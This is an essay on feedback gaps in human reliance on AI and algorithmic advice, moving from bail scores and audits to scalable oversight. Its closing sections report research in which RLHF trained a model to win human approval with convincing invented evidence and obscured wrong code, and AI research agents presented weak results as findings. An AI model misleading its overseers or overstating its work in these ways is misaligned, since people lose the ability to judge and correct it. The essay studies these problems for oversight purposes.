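Something like this may have happened in Kentucky and Virginia. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, cite research showing that judges there often overrode recommendations to release defendants and relied on risk scores less over time. One-sided feedback would explain this, but so would other pressures on judges, and the research doesn't establish which was the cause.

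Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to trust. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Her results fit the idea that judges feel safer making a risky decision when they can point to an algorithm that advised it. So if a court's judges follow the score more often, they haven't necessarily learned that it is accurate.

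### An experiment that revealed every outcome

Green and Chen ran an experiment that showed people the outcome of every case, which a court can't do. In 2019 they recruited 1,156 people online to predict pretrial misconduct and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on loans. Each participant judged 40 real cases. All of the defendants had been released, so their outcomes were known. Some participants saw only a description of each case, while others also saw a risk score.

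The researchers scored each group by how much of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm it closed. A group that did no better than unaided people would score 0 per cent, and one that matched the algorithm would score 100.

| What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The risk score | 46% | 68% |
| The score, then the outcome after each prediction | 1% | 33% |
| The score only after making their own prediction, which they could then revise | 60% | 82% |

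Feedback made people's predictions worse, and in the bail task it removed nearly all the benefit of having the score. The main reason seems to be that outcomes are all-or-nothing, and after seeing the first one, people predicted 0 or 100 per cent much more often. In the bail task, they matched the score on 43 per cent of first predictions but only 26 per cent of later ones.

The speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues also found that feedback pushed people towards extremes, but their method of scoring partly concealed the harm. Green and Chen used the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities:

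$$\text{score}=1-(\text{prediction}-\text{outcome})^2$$

Here the outcome is 1 if the defendant commits misconduct and 0 if not. For a defendant with a 30 per cent risk, a prediction of 30 per cent scores 0.79 on average and a prediction of 0 scores 0.70. Participants' pay depended on this score, so extreme predictions cost them money.

Participants also couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm was. This is not very surprising, because they all used the same algorithm, and its apparent accuracy varied only with the 40 cases each person saw. The more worrying result is that people generally didn't rely on the algorithm more when its predictions were better. Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting the score in both a loan task and a bail task. Only one of the ten results showed people relying more on better predictions, and three showed the reverse. The favourable result came from adding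 explanations in the loan task, but adding them in the bail task was associated with one of the three unfavourable results.

The participants were not judges, and 40 cases are too few to learn much about a noisy prediction. With practice, they might have stopped predicting 0 or 100. But the experiment shows that recovering the missing outcomes wouldn't be enough if courts then gave them to judges one at a time. A judge would probably learn more from a summary of several hundred cases.

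Courts have nevertheless assumed that people can make these adjustments. Green and Chen describe *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a notice about the limitations of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and told courts to use discretion in applying the score to each defendant. Judges can learn from such a notice that the score is sometimes wrong, but they still have to work out in which cases.

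### Two environments in one legal memo

A lawyer who uses a language model may get excellent feedback on one part of its work and almost none on another. Suppose she asks it for a memo arguing that a client's contract is void, and the memo cites ten earlier cases. (The figures for lawyers and companies in this section are invented.) Language models sometimes invent cases, and judges have fined lawyers for filing them. She can look up all ten in a legal database within minutes. She gets a clear answer while she is still using the same model, and looking up a case doesn't change whether it exists. This is about as kind an environment as there can be for learning how often the model invents cases.

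She gets this feedback only if she checks. Like the legal assistant who stopped reading contracts, a colleague who files the model's memos unread learns of a mistake only when somebody complains. If one memo in 20 contains an invented case and opponents or judges notice half of those, he has a 60 per cent chance of hearing no complaint in 20 filings.

Checking whether a genuine case supports the memo's claim takes longer, because the lawyer has to read the case, and two competent lawyers may disagree about it. She also can't find a missing case by checking the ones that are there. If the model left out the most important precedent, all ten citations could be correct, and she might learn of the omission only when her opponent relied on that precedent.

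She will find it even harder to tell whether the argument was any good. If she wins, the reason may be a sympathetic judge, a poor opposing lawyer or overwhelming facts. Suppose the model's arguments raise her chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. To detect this by the usual statistical standard, she would need about 390 cases argued with its help and 390 without, which would take 39 years at 20 judgments a year. She would also have to assign the model's arguments to clients at random, which few clients would accept.

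Forecasts of trial outcomes are hard to check because most cases settle, and the lawyer never learns who would have won. Suppose a model gives each of 100 clients a 70 per cent chance of winning at trial, and 70 of them would indeed win. Eighty settle, including 60 who would have won. Of the 20 who go to trial, only ten win. The lawyer concludes that the model is overconfident, even though its forecast was correct for the 100 clients as a whole.

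The citations help her judge the rest of the memo only to the extent that invented cases and weak arguments occur together. Suppose 20 memos in 100 contain an invented case. Half of those 20 also make a weak argument, as do 24 of the other 80, so 34 per cent of all the memos make a weak argument. If she finds an invented case, the chance of a weak argument rises to 50 per cent, which is a useful warning. If she finds none, the chance falls only to 30 per cent, so she learns very little from a clean check.

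Even this weak connection might not last. If the vendor links the model to a legal database, the model may stop inventing cases without arguing any better. If the lawyer had learned to treat correct citations as a sign of careful work, she would then trust the arguments more for no good reason.

A firm could apply the measures from *From Process to Evidence* to citations immediately, by counting how often its lawyers accept genuine citations and catch invented ones. For arguments, it would first need experienced lawyers to judge which were sound, so it would be measuring agreement with those lawyers.

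### Loans, recruits and one-off decisions

Some company decisions resemble bail decisions. D'Amour once advised a company that wanted to use machine learning to help decide on very small loans. If the model refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the company could check the refusal against repayment records. But it had no repayment records for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

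He also points out that these mistakes hurt different people. A bad loan loses the lender money, while wrongly refusing a loan mostly hurts the applicant, so the lender has less reason to look for the mistakes it can't see. The same is true of bail, where an unnecessary detention hurts the person in jail.

Hiring managers, like Hogarth's personnel manager, don't see how the applicants they reject would have performed. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse recruits. This resembles the bail result and suggests that managers, too, can keep overruling good advice without noticing the harm.

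In company strategy, cases are also scarce. Suppose a retail chain asks an AI for advice on two major decisions a year, such as whether to open shops in another country. Even if the chain could find out whether each recommendation was right, it would need about 47 recommendations, collected over more than 23 years, to tell an adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time from one that is right half the time.

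In practice, the chain sees only whether each venture succeeded, which depends partly on luck. Suppose a sound decision succeeds 60 per cent of the time and an unsound one 40 per cent. Ventures chosen by the better adviser would then succeed 54 per cent of the time, and those chosen by the worse one 50 per cent. The chain would need about 1,220 decisions, or some 600 years, to tell the two advisers apart.

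The executives will probably form an opinion of the AI long before then, perhaps from one memorable success or from how well the advice matched what they already wanted to do. Neither is much help in judging the next recommendation. Studying a single venture in detail can help them find out why it failed. If the AI assumed that shop rents would be half what they were, they don't need 1,220 cases to see the mistake. But that is checking a factual claim in the advice, much as the lawyer checks a citation, and they still don't know whether staying at home would have been better.

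### Which answers someone could supply

Some of these missing answers are expensive or inconvenient to obtain, while others don't exist.

| Decision | What someone could find out | What nobody can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | How judges as a group compare with the score | What a particular detained person would have done |
| Legal work | Whether citations are genuine, and whether other lawyers find the argument sound | What the verdict would have been in a case that settled |
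| Lending and hiring | How some of the people normally refused would have repaid or performed | How the rest of those refused would have done |
| Major strategy | Whether the facts and short-term forecasts in the advice were right | How the company would have fared on the other course |

The missing outcomes are easiest to obtain in lending. A lender could approve 50 loans of $400 each that it would normally refuse. If 20 borrowers repay nothing, it loses $8,000 on them but learns something about a group whose repayment it had never observed. An employer could likewise hire a few candidates whom the AI ranked low, but this costs more and takes longer.

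A court can't release people it believes to be dangerous just to see what happens, because someone could get hurt, and detaining people at random would be indefensible. It doesn't need to do either, because the differences between judges already provide much of the information such experiments would. But it can't easily give each judge her own results. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who averaged about 600 cases each, and the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to be reliable. A judge can learn that most of her colleagues would do better to override the score less often, but she may not know for years whether she is one of the exceptions.

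## How to supply the feedback a setting lacks

Most organisations can obtain some of the feedback their users are missing, though a court may not be able to give each judge her own results. The right method depends on what is wrong with the setting. For example, a random audit provides answers about cases that nobody would otherwise investigate, but it won't help a doctor who has to wait two years for each answer.

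| What is missing | Remedy | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for cases the AI passes over | Random audit | Investigating cases that are mostly fine | Too few checks, or staff choose the suspicious ones |
| Enough AI errors to learn from | Known-answer cases mixed into ordinary work | Preparing realistic cases | Users recognise them |
| News of answers that exist elsewhere | Outcome registry | Record-keeping | Mostly bad news comes back |
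| Answers that arrive in time | Early proxy outcome | Checking the proxy against final outcomes | The proxy measures something else |
| Experience before real use | Practice with instant feedback | Staff time | Practice cases differ from real ones |
| Outcomes that the AI's output hasn't influenced | Hiding the output from people who determine the outcome | They lose whatever help it gave | The output still decides which cases they see |
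| Anything one person could learn alone | Accuracy figures or fixed rules | Central analysis | The figures or rules go out of date |

There is no row for errors that follow no visible cue, because better feedback can't create one.

### Random audits

In the accounts department, the auditor investigates the 160 invoices that the AI flags, and the company pays the other 840, of which 30 contain an overcharge. (The office, hospital and insurance figures below are invented.) To learn about those 840, she can pick 84 with a random number generator and investigate them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. She should find about three overcharges.

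If she finds exactly three, her best estimate is that the AI missed 30, which happens to be correct. But the estimate is very uncertain. If the AI missed $M$ overcharges, the chance that $x$ of them turn up in her sample is:

$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{840-M}{84-x}}{\binom{840}{84}}$$

The 95 per cent interval for $M$ runs from 7 to 81. It contains every value for which the chance of finding three or fewer and the chance of finding three or more are both above 2.5 per cent. Since the AI found 70 overcharges, it could be catching anywhere from 46 to 91 per cent of all overcharges. She also has a 4 per cent chance of finding none and concluding that the AI is missing very little.

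Pooling results from several auditors narrows the interval. Suppose ten auditors use the same AI on similar invoices, each checks 84 of her own 840 unflagged invoices, and together they find 30 overcharges. The interval is now about 21 to 42 misses per 840, so the AI catches between 63 and 77 per cent of the overcharging. The ten also have 30 mistakes to study, which may be enough to notice that many come from one supplier, while a single auditor with three mistakes could learn almost nothing about which invoices to doubt.

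An auditor working alone can check a larger share of the doubtful invoices than of the rest. Suppose the AI gives 140 of the 840 invoices a borderline score, and 24 of the 30 misses are among them. If she checks 42 borderline invoices and 42 of the others, the standard error of her estimate is 12 misses, compared with 16 if she picks all 84 at random. She would have to check about 144 invoices at random to do as well.

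She then has to correct for having checked a larger share of the borderline group than of the others. Each miss she finds in the borderline group represents about 3.3 misses, and each miss among the others represents about 16.7. If she finds seven in the borderline group and none elsewhere, her estimate is 23. Without the correction it would be 70. She should also keep checking the others, because they include any mistakes the AI makes with confidence. Even if she checks 42 of them and finds no misses, the whole group of 700 could plausibly contain as many as 46.

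The simple audit adds 84 investigations to the 160 the auditor already does, and finds three more overcharges. That is 28 investigations per overcharge, compared with about two for flagged invoices. A manager who judges the audit by the money it recovers will probably cancel it, even though its main value is the estimate of what the AI misses. The auditor may also be tempted to swap a dull invoice for a suspicious one. She would find more overcharges that way, but she could no longer use the result to estimate how many remain.

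### Known-answer cases in ordinary work

When AI errors are rare, an organisation can add some. It can mix known-answer cases, where the right answer is already established, into ordinary work to test the person relying on the AI.

Airports have long supplied missing feedback to the security officers who X-ray baggage. These officers almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use software that adds stored images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the officer whether she caught the fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU regulation, officers at many airports who catch too few fakes must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

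At the airport in the study, officers caught 88 per cent of the projected weapons. But when 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A bomb might float at an odd angle, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They found these problems in 65 per cent of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of images of bags.

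Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images seemed realistic. The 88 per cent is harder to interpret, though. If officers caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82 per cent of the realistic ones. Officers might also learn to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons.

Planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10 per cent of the ordinary displays contained a T, and people tend to miss rare targets. Adding 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped students find more Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

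The later experiments suggest limits to what an organisation can expect from planting errors. When students looked for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that students looked more at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but did not inspect more shapes overall. The benefit also seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback alone. If the same is true of AI errors, planting misread dates will help users catch them but not invented names, and the benefit may fade once the planting stops.

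*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes using planted mistakes to test whether people notice bad AI advice, with healthcare as its example. The paper argues for such drills but does not report a trial of one. A hospital that ran a drill would have to withdraw each false recommendation before anyone used it to treat a patient.

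The most realistic planted errors are ones the AI has really made, and a random audit is a good source because it also finds the errors that ordinary feedback hides. Before using them, the organisation can ask a few users to sort a mixture of planted and ordinary cases. If they can tell which is which, the planted cases need more work. Some should contain correct advice, since otherwise a user could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. (Some AI models can recognise tests too, which is a separate problem.)

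By the statistical standard used for the claims handler, an organisation needs about 33 planted errors to distinguish a user who catches 90 per cent of them from one who catches 70 per cent. Planting one each working day would take nearly seven weeks. The organisation should also reveal each planted error promptly. Otherwise, if the AI is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and the organisation adds 5 planted errors, a user who doesn't know about the planting will see 7 errors in 105 cases and think the AI is more than three times as unreliable as it is.

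### Registries and early outcomes

Sometimes the right answer exists but never reaches the person who used the AI. An outcome registry stores the AI's output, the AI's version and the user's decision, adds the outcome when it arrives, and sends the full record back to the user.

The emergency physician heard about 60 of the chatbot's 1,000 diagnoses, and half of those were mistakes. A registry could help by sending her the same number of outcomes, selected more fairly. If it traced 60 of the 1,000 patients at random, she would hear of about 54 correct diagnoses and 6 mistakes, which matches the chatbot's true accuracy of 90 per cent. This calculation assumes she weighs every case equally, but she might still give too much weight to the six mistakes. The registry's sample would be biased if it relied on patients who return to the same hospital, or if staff reported only the cases that ended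 badly.

When final outcomes take too long, an organisation can use a proxy, an earlier outcome that stands in for the one it cares about. Suppose the hospital counts a chatbot's diagnosis as doubtful if the patient comes back within three days. The chatbot is wrong about 10 per cent of patients with chest pain and 20 per cent of those with back pain. But doctors tell everyone with chest pain to return if anything changes, so 15 per cent come back, compared with 5 per cent of those with back pain. The physician would learn to distrust the chatbot more on chest pain than on back pain, even though it is wrong half as often on chest pain. To detect this problem, the hospital should take old cases with known final diagnoses and check, separately for each complaint, whether returning patients had more wrong diagnoses.

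Child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, face a version of this problem when they use a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) notes that the workers think about a child's immediate safety, while the model predicts indirect proxies for risk over a much longer period. The county designed the model this way to complement the workers, but they were unsure how to combine its predictions with their own judgment. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also cites work on the errors that arise when a proxy differs from the outcome an agency cares about.

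If the county trained workers with feedback on the outcome the model predicts, they would learn to predict that outcome. A worker who correctly judged that a child was in danger that night could get feedback that she was wrong.

### Practice before real use

Users can also gain experience before they start using the AI. Hogarth and Soyer's simulated experience lets people watch outcomes one after another instead of reading a description of the odds. An insurer could similarly let a new claims handler draw old claims at random and see what the AI recommended and what the right answer was for each. She could go through 200 in an afternoon. However, if the insurer has right answers only for claims it paid, the simulation will have the same gap as ordinary experience.

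Practice with feedback can teach people to predict an AI's mistakes. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), participants predicted whether an AI would correctly answer questions about photographs, such as "Is it raining?" They practised on 50 photographs, then were tested on 50 more without feedback. Those who had received instant feedback during practice were right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those who hadn't. Another group had to predict the AI's exact answer, and feedback raised their score from 21 to 51 per cent. Also showing people the AI's confidence, or which parts of the photograph it was using, did not reliably improve their predictions further.

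The gains are large, but each result comes from only 14 people with feedback and 14 without. Each person also saw the same question throughout, which made patterns in the AI's answers easier to spot. For instance, it usually answered "no" to the question about rain, whatever the photograph showed.

A larger experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), had a disappointing result. In it, 234 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right about 80 per cent of them. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants practised on eight more. They judged whether the AI's advice was correct, adjusted the words it had highlighted as evidence, and then saw the right answers. The researchers expected this practice, which they call debugging, to help people recognise when the AI was reliable.

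Practice didn't improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. After practising, they switched to the AI's answer in 28 per cent of disagreements instead of 34 per cent, and their own accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. Participants across the whole experiment thought the AI had been right on fewer than six in ten reviews, when it had been right on eight in ten.

The practice may explain the failure, because the AI was wrong about half of the practice reviews. He and colleagues chose that proportion to encourage critical thinking and to avoid revealing how accurate the AI was. In Hogarth's terms, they made the learning setting differ from the target setting. But participants had underestimated the AI just as much before they practised, and changes in reliance did not differ significantly between those who practised and those who simply judged eight more reviews. So the practice may have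 done no harm, and eight cases may have been too few to help. A trainer who wants to include many errors should at least tell people how common errors are in real use.

### Accuracy figures and what the AI leaves out

An institution that knows its AI's accuracy could tell users. Lu and Yin's participants relied more on a model described as 80 per cent accurate than on one described as 50 per cent accurate. But *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a loan experiment with 281 people in which stating an accuracy of 75 per cent made no difference to reliance compared with giving no figure. Participants made the right decision 54 per cent of the time without the figure and 55 per cent with it. When the researchers added a comparison, such as the reliability of a five-day weather forecast, this fell to 48 per cent. Participants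 would have been right 70 per cent of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

These results don't conflict if people already assume that an AI is fairly accurate. An earlier study described by He and colleagues found that stating an accuracy of 60 or 70 per cent had no effect either, while stating 90 or 95 per cent raised agreement with the AI only from about 75 to 80 per cent. They suspect that participants overestimated their own ability. If so, users need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's. In a pilot without AI advice, 20 people made the right decision only 43 per cent of the time.

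The claims handler's insurer would help her more by publishing two figures, 98 per cent for typed claims and 62 per cent for handwritten ones.

Even separate figures describe only what the AI was built to predict from the information it had. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening that taught novices to compare an AI's prediction with information they had and it lacked. Participants practised making decisions with the AI's help, and came to disagree with it in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their explanations show that they used the written accounts of each case, which the model was not given.

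This approach suits work where no single outcome captures what people are trying to achieve. But novices who learn to decide more like experienced workers may not be making better decisions. Angelova and colleagues found no sign that longer-serving bail judges were better at overriding a risk score, so novices could copy experts' mistakes as well as their insights.

### Teaching individuals or setting rules

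An organisation can work out once when its users should rely on an AI and set a rule, instead of teaching each of them to judge this. Suppose the claims handler is right about 90 per cent of handwritten claims when she decides alone. She makes 80 correct decisions out of 100 if she follows the AI on every claim, and 94 if her insurer tells her to follow it on typed claims and decide handwritten ones herself.

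A rule also requires far fewer right answers than letting each handler learn alone. By the usual standard, it takes about 19 checked claims of each kind to show that the AI does better on typed ones. A central team would need 38 claims, whereas 50 handlers learning separately would need 1,900. When the vendor updates the AI, the team can run the new version on the same claims and change the rule for everyone that week. If nobody does this, the rule may soon be wrong. For example, if the next version reads handwriting correctly 96 per cent of the time, handlers who follow the old rule will do extra work and get worse results.

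Rules can also protect feedback. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) states that once hotline staff decide to investigate a family, neither the investigator nor any caseworker ever sees the risk score. This is meant to keep the score from influencing findings of maltreatment or decisions to remove a child. The rule also makes those findings a fairer check on the score, since investigators can't search harder in response to a high one. The county still learns little about the families it doesn't investigate.

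The best argument for relying on individuals is that they sometimes know things no rule can use. For example, a customer may explain by phone why two dates on her claim don't match. Some bail judges seem to have outperformed the risk score by using such information, but it was hard to identify them reliably.

An organisation can get around that problem by evaluating reasons instead of people. Suppose the insurer lets handlers override the AI if they record why, and then checks a random sample of overrides for each reason. If 70 per cent of the overrides made because "the customer sent a new document" were correct, handlers should keep overriding for that reason. If only 40 per cent of those made because "the claim feels wrong" were correct, the AI was right in the other 60 per cent, and handlers should stop overriding on that basis. Fifty handlers can collect enough examples of each reason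 in months, while one handler might need years.

When the records contain the cue, such as whether a claim was typed or handwritten, a fixed rule is usually better than training. Training is worthwhile for information that the AI never receives.

### Testing whether the remedy worked

An organisation should measure reliance separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. In the next example, claims handlers receive 100 AI recommendations, 80 of which are correct, to pay or refuse a claim.

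| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
| After a general warning that the AI makes mistakes | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 |
| After learning which claims to doubt | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90 |

The warning doubled the number of AI errors that handlers caught, but it also made them reject 12 more correct recommendations. Someone who counted only the errors caught would conclude that the warning had succeeded.

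Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and novices judged tutors' responses to students. The novices followed the AI more and were more accurate overall, but they also over-relied on it more when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers often treat appropriate reliance as simply adopting the AI's advice. By that standard, the novices would look better even when they followed wrong advice.

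If users record their own answers before seeing the advice, a tester can use two stricter measures, which appear in both of the Delft studies:

$$\text{reliance on the AI}=\frac{\text{times the user switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{times the user was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance}=\frac{\text{times the user kept her own right answer}}{\text{times the user was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

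In the hotel-review experiment, people were less willing to take good advice after debugging (the measure fell from 38 to 30 per cent) and no better at resisting bad advice (64 per cent before, 61 after). However, the AI was wrong about only two reviews in each set of ten, so the second measure is based on at most two chances per person.

A tester needs plenty of cases where the AI is wrong. If she gives a handler 50 ordinary claims, the AI is wrong about ten, and the handler catches four of those errors, the result is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. If the handler catches 20 of 50 errors, the range narrows to 26 to 55 per cent. The tester can include extra errors as long as she reports separately how often the handler catches wrong recommendations and accepts correct ones, or weights the results to match the AI's real error rate before calculating overall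 accuracy.

The test cases should be new to the users, because people can do well in practice without learning anything they can use later. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had some people practise guessing an AI's answers to single photographs, while others practised on sets of photographs that had all received the same answer. People guessed correctly 69 per cent of the time with sets and 49 per cent with single photographs. But when everyone was tested on single photographs, those who had practised on sets scored 42 per cent and the others scored 51.

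Feedback should stop before the test. If planted errors work mainly by making errors seem common, as Becker and colleagues suggest, users may be alert while the planting continues but miss errors a month after it stops. The organisation could then keep planting errors permanently, but this would maintain alertness without teaching users anything lasting. The test also needs a comparison group that handles the same number of cases without feedback, since people may improve or tire regardless of the training.

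The insurer could run such a test with three groups of handlers. One group would get the training, one would get the simple rule about handwriting, and one would get neither. If the trained handlers do no better on new claims than those who follow the rule, the insurer should keep the rule and spend the training money on audits.

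## Overseeing AI on tasks with no known right answer

The insurer could test its handlers because somebody had already settled some old claims. But people also ask AI to prove new theorems, carry out research and write long reports, and often nobody can tell whether the result is right. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot judge unaided. Whether an overseer needs such methods depends on why no right answer is known.

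### Four reasons why an answer is missing

| Why the answer is missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It comes late | A ten-year forecast of energy prices | A registry, or an early proxy outcome |
| Checking costs too much | A search of 100,000 documents for a lawsuit | Checking a random sample in depth |
| Only better experts could judge it | A proof in a narrow branch of mathematics | Borrowing those experts, or scalable oversight |
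| Experts disagree on what counts as right | Whether a research paper deserves publication | Choosing a standard |

Registries, proxies and audits can supply at least some of the answers that are late or expensive to get. If the people overseeing the AI lack expertise, better experts can help, as long as they exist and have the time. If nobody is expert enough, the main hope is scalable oversight, which is still experimental. If people disagree about standards, feedback can't settle the disagreement. Somebody has to choose a standard, and the organisation then learns only how well the AI meets it.

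Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Physicists grading an AI in 1880 would have marked it down for doubting the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. The aether was widely accepted in the nineteenth century, until experiments and then relativity led physicists to abandon it.

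### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

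For those results, a mathematician can quickly find out whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so this is a kind environment for learning how often the model's logic fails. For the others, somebody has to read the proof, and OpenAI warns that some may contain problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

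We can't calculate the error rate from these corrections alone. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the flaws in an internal audit, and a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification. To estimate the rate, a reader would need to know how many manuscripts the audit examined as closely as the corrected ones.

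A Lean check also can't confirm that a theorem's definitions match what mathematicians meant. Suppose a proof shows that every "regular" surface has a certain property, but the definition of "regular" accidentally covers only spheres. Lean will accept the proof, although the proof doesn't establish what mathematicians wanted to know. Lean can't show that a result is new or important either, and experts may disagree about importance even after reading every line of the proof.

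The manuscripts are also a selected group. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Anyone who judged the model by the manuscripts alone would overestimate how often it succeeds. OpenAI published statistics on how many problems it had attempted, so readers can partly correct for the selection.

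OpenAI had checked an earlier, smaller release more thoroughly. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it says that its staff helped formalise the proofs in Lean and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. Formalising hundreds of results takes far more work, and the company published the later manuscripts before finishing that work.

### Research that looked finished

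In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a way to grade work that has no answer key. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, they gave an AI agent (a program that uses tools to carry out long tasks) six days, $3,000 of credit for Claude Opus 4.8, and more credit for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions then reviewed the agents' papers.

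The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. But they had dropped their more ambitious ideas after small tests and then presented weak negative results as findings. One reviewer complained that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work.

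Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but the faults were serious enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were similar. An outsider, much like the lawyer with the flawless citations, would have had trouble noticing the problem because the agents did well on the parts that are easy to check, such as whether the code ran.

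The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Conference decisions are a poor standard for testing such a program further. Kirgis and colleagues describe two years in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they agree on 125 of those, which fits both findings. An AI that copied one committee perfectly would match the other on 75 per cent of papers, and so would an AI that rejected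 every paper.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a task with clear right answers can have errors in its answer key. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, surveyed benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and found that most were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. For programming, they chose a revised version of an older benchmark. The older tests rejected more correct programs and accepted more wrong ones than the revised tests do. A language model wrote the revised tests, so they may also contain mistakes.

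Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with one accepted answer each, and ten of those answers are wrong. An AI that gets every question right will score 90. If another AI scores 95, it must have given at least five wrong answers that match the key, perhaps because the key was in its training data. An overseer who trusts the key will choose the worse AI. When a strong AI's answer is marked wrong, someone should therefore check the key as well as the answer.

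### Why approval is weak feedback

If a task has no answer key, the obvious substitute is to ask people whether the output seems right. AI companies do this on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output people rate highly. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, this training rewards whatever convinces them.

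Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on tasks with known answers. They had 35 people judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students judge its computer programs, with ten minutes for each. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it changed people's judgments a great deal:

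| Task and source of training reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

After training, the model's wrong answers were more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

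Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined its code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of questions were unanswerable. The reward model, a program that stood in for human raters during training, was not given the passages at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and may have learned to sound convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

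They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The missing text may not be the whole explanation. When they cut the text again and kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that cutting text short is common in training, and that real raters don't have time to check long passages either.

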